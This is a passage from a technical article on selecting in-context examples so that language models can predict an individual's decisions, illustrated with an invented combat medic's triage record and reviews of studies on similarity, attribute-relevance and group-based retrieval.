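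To find such matches, GraphIC has a language model write out the steps of each solved problem as a graph, with an arrow from each step to the ones that depend on it. The new problem has no solution yet, so the model drafts one. Even a partly wrong draft tends to show the right kind of steps. GraphIC then scores how well the sequence of steps in each solved problem fits the new one.

Fu and colleagues compared this with other ways of choosing eight examples, on two sets of mathematics problems, one set of programming tasks and one set of logic puzzles. The text method used embeddings from BERT, an early language model that Kitware's triage system also uses to pick similar examples. Average accuracy was as follows.

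| How the eight examples were chosen | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 75.5% | 66.5% |
| By cosine between BERT embeddings | 74.9% | 64.8% |
| By GraphIC | 78.3% | 70.8% |

Choosing by text similarity was slightly worse than choosing at random. It helped with programming, raising Llama's score from 57.7% to 60.8%, but it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on one of the mathematics sets from 71.6% to 66.9%.

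In a further test with Llama, Fu and colleagues still used cosine similarity but embedded a formal list of each problem's solution steps instead of its wording. Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 82.5% on the logic puzzles and from 74.2% to 78.3% on the easier mathematics set, and hardly changed on the other two sets. This suggests that much of the problem is the text being embedded, not the cosine measure. For the medic, the equivalent would be to embed a short statement of the deciding factor in each choice.

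Unlike a cosine, GraphIC's score also depends on direction, because one problem can help with another without the reverse being true. Decisions have this asymmetry too. If the medic treats the comrade before a negligent soldier who is bleeding more heavily, the medic would almost certainly do the same if their wounds were equal. The reverse doesn't follow, which limits how much D2 can help with the new case.

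BERT is a weak choice by current standards, and a better embedding model might improve results on the same problems. In *KITE*, Singh, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) tested several embedding models, using a small Qwen model to grade the sentiment of film reviews. Selecting examples by similarity alone scored 49.0% with the best embedding model and 36.3% with the worst, compared with 40.5% for random examples. A project that selects by similarity should therefore test more than one embedding model before judging the method.

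### Near-duplicates and coverage

A second problem with D4 and D6 is that the model learns the same thing from both. The ranking scores each past case separately, so if one routine case scores highly, its near-copies will too. The prompt then fills up with similar cases, which may lead the model to infer that this medic cares only about urgency.

A simple correction is to choose the examples one at a time and penalise any that resemble those already chosen. Suppose the penalty is half a case's cosine with the closest example already in the prompt, and the cosine is 0.95 between D4 and D6, 0.80 between any other two ambush cases, and 0.55 between an ambush case and one from elsewhere. D4 goes in first. D6 now scores 0.89 − 0.475 = 0.415, D1 scores 0.86 − 0.40 = 0.46 and D2 scores 0.84 − 0.40 = 0.44, so D1 goes in next, then D2. The prompt now has one decision about urgency, one about affiliation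 and one about blame.

That prompt is better, but partly by luck. The rule selects D2 because its text differs from D4's, regardless of how it differs. If the pool also contained an ambush case about whether to search for more casualties, with a cosine of 0.85, the rule would select that case instead of D2.

KITE applies the same idea with more theory behind it. It treats the choice as a statistics problem: which few examples would let a simple model predict the answer for this one new case with the least error? At each step it picks the candidate $x$ with the highest value of

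$$\frac{k_S(z,x)^2}{\beta+k_S(x,x)}+\lambda\log\bigl(\beta+k_S(x,x)\bigr)$$

where $z$ is the new case and $S$ the set of examples chosen so far. The term $k_S(z,x)$ is the similarity between $z$ and $x$ that the chosen examples don't already account for, and $k_S(x,x)$ is how much of $x$ is new. The first part of the sum therefore rewards relevance and the second rewards variety, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. The constant $\beta$ is small and keeps the calculation stable.

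Choosing five examples from a bank of 2,000 with KITE instead of plain similarity raised average accuracy across seven sets of classification tasks from 81.2% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1, from 82.3% to 83.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 81.6% to 82.9% for GPT-5.2. With ten examples, the gains grew to 1.9 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, as one would expect if longer lists contain more repetition. The gains are modest, and they are probably slightly overstated because Singh, Ghosal and colleagues report the best of five versions of each method.

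TopicK, the method that Kweon and colleagues propose, looks for missing topics instead of dissimilar text. For a new question $x$ and a candidate example $d$, it adds up over topics $t$:

$$r(x,d)=\sum_t\frac{\text{need}_t(x)\times\text{cover}_t(d)}{\text{known}_t}$$

Here $\text{need}_t(x)$ is how much the question $x$ requires topic $t$, $\text{cover}_t(d)$ is how much the example $d$ covers it, and $\text{known}_t$ is how well the model already answers questions on it without examples. After each pick, $\text{cover}_t$ counts only topics that the chosen examples have not yet covered. For a question about what to call animals that eat plants, for instance, the nearest example is about carnivores, and TopicK then adds one about herbivores and one about omnivores.

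Kweon and colleagues also report some of the best results for plain similarity. On medical exam questions, Claude 3 Haiku scored 53.7% with no examples, 59.5% with five random ones, 66.8% with the five most similar and 69.1% with TopicK. GPT-4o-mini scored 61.7%, 64.2%, 70.3% and 72.4% under the same conditions. An exam question about a disease consists largely of words about that disease, so its text is a good guide to the knowledge it requires. Even so, as the number of examples grew from one to ten, those chosen by plain similarity covered few of the topics a question required and often repeated the ones already covered.

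The division by $\text{known}_t$ can be adapted to a person's decisions. A researcher can run the model on the medic's past cases without any examples and see where it already agrees with the medic. The model would presumably match the medic on D4 and D6, so decisions about urgency would get less weight and decisions about blame would get more.

However, all of these tasks have right answers and no target person. An example of long division helps no matter who wrote it, but an example of triage is useful here only if it reveals something about this medic. The results show that text similarity can miss what a problem depends on and tends to retrieve repetitive examples. They can't show how much either fault matters when predicting one person.

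### Evidence from people's own records

Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023), in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*, tested the method on real people's answers to Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They sampled 100 respondents for each of 15 topics. A fifth of each person's answers, at most 16, formed the pool of examples, and text-davinci-003, a predecessor of ChatGPT, had to predict the rest. For each new question, they ranked the person's earlier opinions by how similar their embeddings were to the question's.

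| What the prompt contained | Exact answer | Right side of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 43% | 62% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% | 65% |
| Demographics, ideology and all opinions | 51% | 69% |
| Demographics, ideology and the 3 most similar opinions | 53% | 69% |
| Demographics, ideology and the 8 most similar opinions | 54% | 70% |
| Only the 3 most similar opinions | 51% | 67% |
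| Only the 8 most similar opinions | 52% | 68% |

The last column merges answers such as "very likely" and "somewhat likely". Adding the person's own opinions to the demographics raised exact accuracy by four points, and keeping only the eight most similar opinions raised it by another three. Three similar opinions with no other information did as well as the full list with demographics. Selection mostly helped the model predict the exact answer, and made almost no difference to predicting which side of the scale the person was on.

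Two features of the experiment limit what its results show about triage. Each pool contained only answers on the same broad topic as the test question, so even an unselected opinion was fairly relevant. The experiment also lacked a comparison with eight randomly chosen opinions, so it is unclear whether similarity or just a shorter list helped the model.

The effect varied a good deal by topic. Adding the eight opinions to demographics and ideology raised accuracy from 51% to 63% on guns but lowered it from 49% to 48% on automation.

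Hwang and colleagues also describe a common error that closely resembles the medic's case. In their example, the model had to predict a Black Democrat's answer to a survey question about how well "supporter of the Black Lives Matter movement" described them. The model correctly predicted that the description fitted when it had only the person's demographics and ideology. It switched to the wrong answer when the prompt also included the person's earlier answer that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. The two questions have almost the same wording and answer choices, but they are about different causes.

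Later studies compare similarity with other simple rules. *Are Longer Prompts Always Better?* (2024), a paper on product recommendation, distinguishes three ways to sample a user's history: the latest items, random items and the items most similar to the candidates. Using the latest items makes sense if people change, and random selection is the baseline that any more sophisticated rule should beat.

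In *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison on real people. They collected interviews with 1,000 public figures and had GPT-4.1 answer questions from each person's most recent interviews as that person would. For 100 of these people, they had more than a thousand earlier questions and answers per person, and they compared several ways of choosing which ones to show the model. They measured similarity as the cosine between the new question and each earlier question. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how closely each generated answer matched the person's real answer.

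| What the prompt contained | Match with the real answer (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Only the person's name | 3.27 |
| 100 items in date order | 3.24 |
| 1,000 items in date order | 3.34 |
| 100 random items | 3.38 |
| 10 most similar items | 3.46 |
| 100 most similar items | 3.52 |
| 50 most similar and 50 recent items | 3.54 |

Ten similar items did better than a hundred random ones, which is good evidence that choosing by similarity finds useful material in a long record. Going from ten similar items to a hundred added only 0.06. Two other models acting as judges also rated the similar items above the first hundred in date order, although one rated the prompt with 1,000 items marginally highest. Both found that the 1,000-item prompt led to the fewest contradictions of known facts.

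The differences are small on a five-point scale. When Li and colleagues had people check pairs of answers that the judges had scored one point apart, the people agreed with the judges less than half the time. GPT-4.1 also already had a lot of information about these public figures, which it would not have about a medic. Most importantly, an interview answer largely repeats things the person has said before, whereas a decision in a new case has no earlier version to retrieve. Someone asked about their childhood, for example, will have described it in an earlier interview, and a search by topic will find it.

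Choosing examples by similarity did not work best in every comparison. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) used people's past reviews of books, films and music to help a Qwen model write new reviews in their style. The most recent reviews worked best and random ones worst, with two kinds of similarity search in between. Recency may matter less for a medic whose whole record comes from one afternoon's questionnaire, since the order of the cases is almost no evidence of how the medic has changed. If the record covers years of service, a recent decision about blame could well be more useful than an old one.

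One explanation for these mixed results is that similarity helps only when choosing among examples that already come from the person. *Understanding the Role of User Profile* (2024) found that user histories improve a model's output mainly through information specific to the user, and that similar content helps only when combined with that information. *APeB* (July 2026), a benchmark in which models choose items for users, also supports this explanation. It reports that a user's own history worked better than a shuffled or altered one, while adding more of that history had limited benefit.

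*APeB* also shows how a test can make similarity look more useful than it is. Language models beat a trained recommendation system when the wrong options were random items, because matching the general subject was enough to rule out most of them. Most of that advantage disappeared when the wrong options were items the user had also looked at. A triage test would have the same problem if one option were obviously off the subject.

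Other recent work rejects similarity as the goal. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants something relaxing for Friday night. The most similar past record also mentions Friday night but shows a taste for suspense. The paper proposes training the selector on the quality of the model's final output, which requires much more data than one medic can supply.

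*Less Is Personal* (September 2026) has a test that is easier to reuse. The test replaces one of the target user's records with a comparable one from another user, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and measures how much worse the output becomes. Replacing D4 with another medic's decision about the same two wounds hardly changes the prompt, so D4 scores almost zero on this test despite having the highest cosine similarity. Replacing D2 could make the output much worse, since another medic might have treated the drunk driver. The test requires other people's answers to similar cases, which a project with a fixed questionnaire will have.

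### Case-based reasoning

Case-based reasoning, a method much older than language models, decides a new case by looking up similar old ones. A program stores past cases as explicit features, such as a deductible of $500 or a family of four, then finds the cases nearest to the new one and adapts their decisions. Because the features are separate, the program can weight each one differently, which a single cosine similarity over the whole text does not allow.

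*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, by Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (October 2025), compares a system of this kind with language models. The system was built for military triage, and the researchers applied it to choosing among four health insurance plans. The only attribute was risk tolerance, the willingness to accept, for example, a higher deductible in return for a lower premium. The researchers invented three target decision-makers, Alex, Brie and Chad, with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1.

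The system first works through 5,000 training cases with known choices. It analyses each choice, partly by simulating outcomes, stores it with the level of risk tolerance it reflects, and learns how much weight each feature should have. For a new case it then takes each of the four plans in turn and retrieves the stored cases most like choosing that plan. If those neighbours $i$ have risk tolerances $u_i$ and similarity weights $w_i$, the estimate for plan $d$ is

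$$\hat{u}(d)=\frac{\sum_i w_i u_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and the system picks the plan whose estimate is closest to the target's value. If the four plans come out at 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, it gives Alex the first, Brie the second and Chad the fourth.

The language models received a description of each target but no past cases. They used the vote that Hu and colleagues devised for triage, with five runs for the target and five for the other two. On 1,000 test cases for each target, overall accuracy was 89.5% for GPT-5 and 89.2% for both GPT-4 and case-based reasoning, a difference of about nine choices out of 3,000.

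GPT-4 and GPT-5 were nearly perfect for Alex and Chad but did much worse for Brie, whose attitude to risk is moderate. Case-based reasoning did better for Brie, but since the totals are almost equal, it must have done worse elsewhere, presumably for Chad. Mainali and colleagues suggest that a moderate attitude is hard to describe without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes. Past decisions avoid that difficulty, because three plans that Brie chose would show how much risk she accepts without a verbal description.

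The study did not test that, however, since it never put retrieved cases into a language model's prompt. Its correct answers also came from a neural network that estimated the risk tolerance behind each plan, so the system that learned from 5,000 such answers had an advantage in reproducing them. The study does offer a way around the medic's problem, because learned weights could make blame count for much more than the setting of a case. Six decisions, or even sixty, are far too few to learn many weights from one person, so the weights would have to come from other people's decisions or from someone who already knows which features matter most in the new case.

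## Choosing examples by the attribute at stake

Someone who already knows which attribute a new decision depends on doesn't need thousands of past cases to learn it. In the case of the negligent soldier, a researcher can decide that the attribute is blame, then look for past decisions that depended on blame. A past decision's attribute relevance is the degree to which it depended on the attribute at stake in the new case.

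### Adding relevance to the score

The procedure has three steps.

1. Name the attribute on which the new case turns.
2. Give each past decision a relevance score for that attribute, from 0 to 1. A useful test is to imagine the same case with both patients equal on the attribute. If the person would then have had no reason to prefer the patient they chose, the score is 1. If the choice would have been the same for other reasons, it is 0.
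3. Rank the past decisions by relevance, or by a mix of relevance and scenario similarity, and put the top $k$ in the prompt.

The second step can be done in advance by scoring every decision on every attribute, but the first must be repeated for each new case. *VISPA* (2026) automates a similar step for a system that presents several viewpoints on a question. The system scores a long list of values against the question using an entailment model, which rates how well one text supports another, and keeps the highest-scoring values. These worked better than the same number of values chosen at random.

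For a new case $x$, a past decision $d$ and an attribute $a$, the mixed score is

$$s(x,d)=(1-w)\cos(\mathbf{e}_x,\mathbf{e}_d)+w\,\text{rel}_a(d)$$

where $w$ sets how much relevance counts. With $w=0.5$, the invented medic's record looks like this.

| Decision | Cosine | Relevance to blame | Mixed score | Rank by cosine | Rank by mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.92 | 4 | 1 |
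| D5 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.79 | 6 | 2 |
| D4 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.455 | 1 | 3 |
| D6 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.445 | 2 | 4 |
| D1 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.43 | 3 | 5 |
| D3 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.305 | 5 | 6 |

With $k=3$, the prompt now contains D2, D5 and D4. In two of the three, the medic treated the blameless patient first, so the examples favor treating the comrade, the victim of the negligence, whereas those chosen by similarity favored treating the negligent soldier.

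Even at equal weights, relevance has more influence than similarity, because the relevance scores range from 0 to 1 while the cosines range only from 0.58 to 0.91. D2 enters the top three once $w$ passes 0.02, and D2 and D5 take the first two places once it passes 0.25. Any higher $w$ below 1 gives the same three examples. Similarity then mostly breaks ties, which is still useful in a larger record for finding the most comparable of, say, twenty decisions about blame.

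### How the selector influences the answer

Both prompts are true records of the same person, but they support opposite answers. Whoever designs the selector, the program that picks the examples, therefore influences the model's answer.

Most of that influence comes from the first step. If the researcher had named urgency instead of blame, D4 would have scored 0.955, D6 0.945 and D1 0.43, and the prompt would have contained the same three examples that were chosen by similarity. Naming blame as the attribute at stake partly decides the case, and the medic may not agree that the case is about blame.

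This influence is hard to notice because someone who checks the prompt finds only genuine decisions and may reasonably take the output for the medic's own view. A project can limit the problem by fixing its selection rule before seeing the model's answers and by asking the medic which attributes matter in a case. It can also run the model with both selections. If the answers differ, the choice of examples has determined the result, and the medic should decide the case personally.

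### Relevance without similarity

Recent work on personal assistants suggests how much similarity search can miss. In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 1,936 questions for constructed users, where the best answer depends on something the user revealed while talking about another topic. For example, the right nacho toppings may depend on the user's religion. With 200 past conversations per user, an embedding search put at least one relevant conversation in its top ten for 34% of the questions, and for less than 1% of the 895 hardest.

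The test makes similarity search look especially bad because Okite and colleagues deliberately chose relevant conversations that were unlike the question and irrelevant ones that resembled it. It shows how completely the search can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use.

They also asked language models to rank 30 conversations that included the relevant one. On the hardest questions, Qwen-3.5-27B put it in the top ten 13% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 8%. A random ranking would do so about a third of the time. Telling the models to look beyond surface similarity raised these figures to 35% and 12%, so even the better result was about as good as chance. Evidently, a general instruction to find what is relevant is not enough. Naming the attribute may work better because it is more specific, but they did not test this.

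In the last part of the study, which used histories of 50 conversations, models received different amounts of help. The figures are the share of answers that fitted the user.

| What the model received | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3-flash |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 47% | 43% |
| The user's side of all 50 conversations | 51% | 57% |
| Only the relevant conversation or conversations | 71% | 80% |
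| The attribute, stated outright | 95% | 96% |

Finding the right material helped much more than including everything. Stating the attribute helped even more, but here it was a simple fact, such as an age group, and a medic's attitude to blame is harder to put into words. In *APeB*, replacing users' histories with preferences extracted from them modestly improved the results of GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 but did not improve those of GPT-5.2.

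Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, avoid naming attributes altogether. They score a past statement $c$ by how much it raises a model's probability of the right answer $a$ to a question $q$:

$$\text{Sal}(c)=\log p(a\mid q,c)-\log p(a\mid q)$$

If adding D2 to the prompt raised the probability of the medic's real choice from 0.4 to 0.6, D2 would score $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. An example that only shares the case's topic scores close to zero. Calculating the score requires the right answer, which is unknown for a new case, so Qin and colleagues train a model to predict which statements would score well.

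The tests used four collections of long conversations with constructed users. When a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model answered, selection by cosine similarity gave an average accuracy of 62.4%. Selection by the formula, using the right answers, gave 66.1%, and the fully trained system reached 84.9%. Most of the gain from 66.1% to 84.9% came from training, since a system trained on labels from similarity reached 82.6%. The formula made the largest difference, 8.8 points, on the collection where the model most needed to infer unstated preferences.

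One person's record is too small for training of this kind, but a researcher can still apply the formula to it by treating each recorded decision in turn as the new case and measuring which of the others make the medic's actual choice more probable. For 40 decisions, this takes 40 prompts without an example and 1,560 with one. The researcher might find that D2 and D5 help to predict each other, even if nobody had labeled them as decisions about blame.

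### SPICA's retrieval for groups

*SPICA* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published experiment on this kind of selection. It combines similarity with measures of what the target cares about, but its targets are groups, not individual people. The task was to answer sensitive questions in a way that each of four US groups would find appropriate. The groups were Democrats and Republicans, each divided by whether they regularly took part in religious activities.

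The examples come from a bank of scenarios, each consisting of a user's question, five kinds of response, and individual people's ratings of those responses from 1 (inappropriate) to 5 (appropriate). The five kinds are a polite refusal, brief facts, detailed facts, several perspectives, and an opinion. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and language models, and only from conversations in which participants were asked to discuss values or controversial topics. Each of 544 people rated responses to 15 questions, and at least two people from every group rated each scenario. Chen and colleagues used 360 scenarios as possible examples, 150 for tuning, and 75 for the final test.

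Keeping each person's ratings separate makes it possible to calculate two measures for a group. Let $r_p(x',y)$ be person $p$'s rating of response $y$ in scenario $x'$, with $P$ the group's raters and $Y$ the responses. Stability is high when members of the group agree:

$$g_{\text{stability}}(x')=-\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl(r_p(x',y)-\bar r(x',y)\bigr)^2$$

Here $\bar r(x',y)$ is the group's average rating of that response. Contrast is high when individual members strongly prefer some responses to others:

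$$g_{\text{contrast}}(x')=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\bigl(r_p(x',y)-\bar r_p(x')\bigr)^2$$

In this formula, $\bar r_p(x')$ is one person's average rating across the responses. Suppose two people each rate two responses, a refusal and an opinion. If both rate the refusal 1 and the opinion 5, stability is 0, its maximum, and contrast is 4. If both rate everything 3, stability is still 0 because they agree, but contrast is also 0 because neither prefers one response to the other. If one person rates the opinion 5 and the refusal 1, and the other does the reverse, contrast is 4 but stability falls to −4.

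The method then combines these measures with the distance $d(x,x')$ between the texts of the new question and the scenario:

$$\bar d(x,x')=w_d\,d(x,x')+w_s\,g_{\text{stability}}(x')+w_c\,g_{\text{contrast}}(x')+c$$

The scenarios with the lowest totals become the examples. Linear regression finds the weights for each group. It looks for the combination that best predicts the mismatch between the group's ratings in one scenario and its ratings in another:

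$$L=\Bigl(\sum_{y\in Y}\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x',y)\bigr)^2\Bigr)^{1/2}$$

A good example is a question on which the group wants the same kind of response as on the new one. With GPT-4o's responses, the new measures lowered the average mismatch from 1.602 to 1.419. The reduction was largest for religious Democrats (1.524 to 1.263) and smallest for non-religious Republicans (1.531 to 1.439). These figures probably overstate the improvement a little because they come from the same 150 scenarios used to set the weights.

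Chen and colleagues also compared four prompt formats. For each example question, a prompt showed either the best-rated response alone or both the best and the worst, and it gave either the responses themselves or instructions describing them. Among 240 new raters, showing both the best and worst responses raised GPT-4o's ratings the most, by 0.10 points over the same model without examples. Showing only the best response lowered ratings by 0.04. An instruction describing the best response raised them by 0.07, and instructions describing both the best and worst lowered them by 0.01.

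The final evaluation, with 120 people, compared SPICA with retrieval by similarity alone. The first two columns of figures give the change in GPT-4o's rating compared with no examples. SPICA here uses the best and worst responses.

| Group | Similarity only | SPICA | SPICA's gain over similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.113 | +0.100 | −0.01 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.127 | +0.047 | −0.08 |
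| Religious Republicans | −0.074 | +0.089 | +0.16 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.111 | +0.052 | +0.16 |
| Average of all four | +0.019 | +0.072 | +0.05 |

Examples chosen by similarity made the answers worse for both Republican groups, while SPICA's examples improved them for every group. But both Democratic groups improved more with similarity alone. The average difference was not statistically significant. The gain was significant for non-religious Republicans ($p=0.044$) and just short of significant for religious Republicans ($p=0.051$), which is weak evidence with four groups to compare. The pattern also changed with Llama 3 8B, where non-religious Democrats gained the most, at 0.18 points.

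Another problem with crediting the gain to better retrieval is that the similarity condition showed only the best response to each example question, while SPICA showed the best and the worst. In the earlier comparison of formats, where the retrieved scenarios were the same, that change alone improved results by 0.14 points on average, and by 0.15 for religious Republicans and 0.20 for non-religious Republicans. The format could therefore account for the whole gain. A cleaner test would use the same format for both retrieval methods.

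### Adapting SPICA to one person

SPICA's measures would need changes to work for a single medic. Stability compares different people's ratings, so with one person and one answer per case it is always zero. The natural replacement is self-agreement, which is how often the medic gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Contrast needs graded ratings, so the medic would have to rate how appropriate each option is. If the record contains only choices, coded 1 for the patient treated first and 0 for the other, contrast is 0.25 for every case and can't distinguish between cases.

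Even then, a routine decision like D4 would score well on both, although it reveals little about this medic in particular. With a group, too, agreement inside it doesn't show that outsiders disagree. One way to correct this is to add a measure of distinctiveness:

$$g_{\text{distinct}}(d)=\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\bigl(r_{\text{medic}}(d,y)-\bar r_{\text{others}}(d,y)\bigr)^2$$

D4 would then score close to zero. D2 would score higher if many other medics rated the two patients equally. The measure requires other medics to rate the same cases.

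Setting the weights is harder. SPICA can compare ratings across questions because every scenario offers the same five kinds of response, but "treat the passenger" and "treat the bystander" are comparable only if someone describes both as treating the blameless patient, which requires the attribute labels again. One medic's ratings would also give rather noisy weights, so it may be better to estimate the weights from a group of medics and use the target person's own ratings for everything else.

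Attribute relevance would still be necessary, because stability, contrast and distinctiveness depend only on the past case. They favour the same examples whatever the new case is about.

### Mislabelled attributes

A decision can be recorded correctly but labeled with the wrong reason. D1 looks like a decision about affiliation because the medic treated a soldier before a civilian, but the medic may have chosen the soldier because the soldier could help defend the convoy. If D1 is labeled with affiliation, the selector would show it whenever affiliation is at stake, as evidence of a loyalty the medic may not have.

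One sign of mislabelling is that decisions with the same label don't help to predict one another. If the model predicts D1 no better when shown the other affiliation decisions than when shown random ones, the label needs checking. Another sign is that two people labelling independently disagree.

A stated reason may not identify the attribute that decided a choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compares the attributes that models name as decisive with those that their choices reveal. In a hospital setting with six attributes, a simple model of GPT-5-mini's behaviour predicted 84.7% of its further choices, but the attribute that GPT-5-mini named as decisive agreed with that behavioural model only 64.4% of the time. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 89.0% and 56.0%. These results are not direct evidence about medics, because the subjects were language models, but they are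 a reason to check the labels that a model gives to decisions.

The same study removes an attribute from a case, or makes the options equal on it, to test whether the choice changes. This check also works on people. For D1, the researcher could ask about two soldiers, one from the medic's unit and one from another. If the medic no longer has a preference, affiliation was probably not the reason. The check requires an extra question per label, so it is best used for the decisions the selector picks most often.

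### A consideration missing from the list

The selector can only use attributes that somebody has thought to list. Suppose the medic tends to treat parents of young children first. If parenthood isn't on the list, decisions based on it get a relevance of zero for every listed attribute.

The gap can become apparent when a new case scores low on every listed attribute, or when two past decisions have the same labels but opposite outcomes. The model's errors may also share a feature that nobody labelled, in which case the medic can say whether that feature mattered.

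*From Weights to Words* (2026) offers a way to involve people earlier. A language model first found ten dimensions in a set of moral dilemmas, such as social harmony and adherence to tradition. In an experiment, 450 people each made 20 choices between two actions. Some saw the three most relevant dimensions below the options and could give feedback on them. A parallel experiment used films. A triage project could likewise show people its own attributes and let them give feedback, with a space for "something else". Until the list of attributes is reliable, it also makes sense to keep one place in the prompt for the most similar case, whatever its labels.

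### Two attributes in conflict

The negligent soldier's case involves both blame and urgency, so naming only one of them biases the selection of examples. As before, a sign of this bias is that the answer changes with the attribute the researcher names.

Averaging the two relevance scores does not work well here. D4 and D6 each score 1 for urgency and 0 for blame, and D2 and D5 score the reverse, so all four average 0.5. The mixed scores are then 0.705 for D4, 0.695 for D6, 0.67 for D2 and 0.54 for D5. A prompt with two examples would therefore contain D4 and D6, which are both about urgency. Taking the best example for each attribute gives D4 and D2, which at least shows the model both considerations.

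That pair still doesn't show how the medic weighs one attribute against the other. The most useful example for that is a decision in which both were at stake. The selector can find one by scoring each decision by the smaller of its two relevance scores instead of their average. Every decision in the medic's record scores zero this way, a sign that the researcher needs to collect such a case.

### Examples from one end of the scale

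Another weakness of D2 and D5 is that the medic treated the blameless patient first in both. A prompt built from them contains no case in which a patient was at fault but it made no difference to the medic's decision. The model may conclude that the medic always treats the blameless patient first, however minor the other patient's fault or however serious their wound.

Models also tend to repeat whichever answer is most common in their examples. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured this by changing only the four examples given to a Llama 3.1 8B model that had to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. On one dataset, two human raters accepted 56.5% of the answers, with a second model settling their disagreements.

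| Accepted answers among the four examples | Share the model accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% |
| 2 | 55.5% and 55.0% (two sets) |
| 3 | 86.0% |

The effect went in only one direction. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned toward accepting, so examples that favoured acceptance pushed it much further, while the opposite examples only offset that tendency. A second dataset showed a similar pattern. However, they tested only one set of examples with each imbalance, and the set that favoured acceptance also had a different mix of questions. If triage models behave the same way, one that already favours the more urgent patient could shift sharply after a few examples like D4 and D6 but hardly respond to D2 and D5.

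The shape of the effect varies between tasks. *BiasICL* (2025) reports that models reading medical images predicted cancer or a collapsed lung more often as the number of positive examples in the prompt grew, and that the relationship was almost linear.

Counting the outcomes among the selected examples shows whether a selector has this problem. Ordinary accuracy can hide it. If the medic treats the blameless patient first in 16 of 20 test cases, a model that always does so scores 80%. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) uses balanced accuracy in a similar situation, where most past answers are the same. For the medic it would be

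$$\text{BA}=\tfrac12\bigl(\text{Acc}_{\text{blameless first}}+\text{Acc}_{\text{blameworthy first}}\bigr)$$

where each term is the model's accuracy on the cases in which the medic made that choice. The model that always favours the blameless patient then scores (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, no better than a coin toss.

The usual remedy is to include decisions with both outcomes, much as Kitware requires its examples to cover every score level. But the medic's record has no decision in which a blameworthy patient came first, and inventing one would misrepresent the medic. The researcher can instead collect cases in which the fault ranges from a moment's carelessness to deliberate harm. If the medic still treats the blameless patient first every time, the one-sided prompt is accurate. If the medic's choice changes at some point in that range, the prompt should include the examples on either side of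 it.

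## What each example should show: the choice, the reason or a score

After picking the past cases, a researcher has to decide what to write under each one. The simplest option is the person's choice. Here is a complete prompt that shows only the choice, with D2 as its only example.

> Predict which patient this medic would treat first.
>
> Past case: A convoy is under attack. A drunk driver has crashed, injuring himself and his passenger. Their wounds are equally serious. Treated first: the passenger.
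>
> New case: A convoy is under attack. A soldier's negligence has injured him and a comrade. The negligent soldier is bleeding more heavily. Treated first:

An example can also include the medic's reason (invented here, like the rest of the record).

> Predict which patient this medic would treat first.
>
> Past case: A convoy is under attack. A drunk driver has crashed, injuring himself and his passenger. Their wounds are equally serious. Treated first: the passenger. Reason: the driver caused the crash, but I'd have gone to him first if he had been bleeding badly.
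>
> New case: A convoy is under attack. A soldier's negligence has injured him and a comrade. The negligent soldier is bleeding more heavily. Treated first:

This prompt favours the negligent soldier, whereas the first one favoured his comrade. None of the medic's six decisions required weighing blame against urgency, so no selection of choices alone can show how the medic would decide the new case. A reason can, because it may include what the medic would have done had the facts been different, though the medic may be wrong about that.

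The third format replaces the choice with scores.

> Merit focus means ranking patients by their moral responsibility for the situation. For each patient, rate from 0 to 100 how strongly treating that patient first would show merit focus.
>
> Past case: A convoy is under attack. A drunk driver has crashed, injuring himself and his passenger. Their wounds are equally serious. Passenger: 90. Drunk driver: 10.
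>
> New case: A convoy is under attack. A soldier's negligence has injured him and a comrade. The negligent soldier is bleeding more heavily. Scores:

Here the model only rates the options, and a program picks the one closest to the medic's target profile, as in Kitware's Phase 1 system. The example contains nothing about the medic, since the scores, 90 and 10, describe the two options and would be the same whoever made the decision. So a project could use one set of scored cases for everyone.

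### Choices and scores compared

*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both choices and scores as examples, using constructed profiles as targets. Kitware did the work with DARPA funding, but the cases are not about triage.

They adapted two public datasets. The Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC) contains moral questions from Reddit and chatbot answers to them. Three people annotated every answer, noting whether it agreed with a moral rule of thumb and which of six values the rule involved: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. For each value, agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and anything else as 0. The researchers added up the three annotators' numbers and rescaled the sum, which runs from −3 to 3, to seven levels from 0 to 1. For example, if two annotators say an answer agrees with a rule about care and one says it disagrees, the sum is 1 and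 the answer scores 0.67 on care. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, has pairs of answers that people rated from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

A target sets a desired value for one or more attributes. If $s_a(o)$ is the score of option $o$ on attribute $a$, and $t_a$ is the target value, the program picks the option with the smallest distance

$$d(o)=\sqrt{\sum_a\bigl(s_a(o)-t_a\bigr)^2}$$

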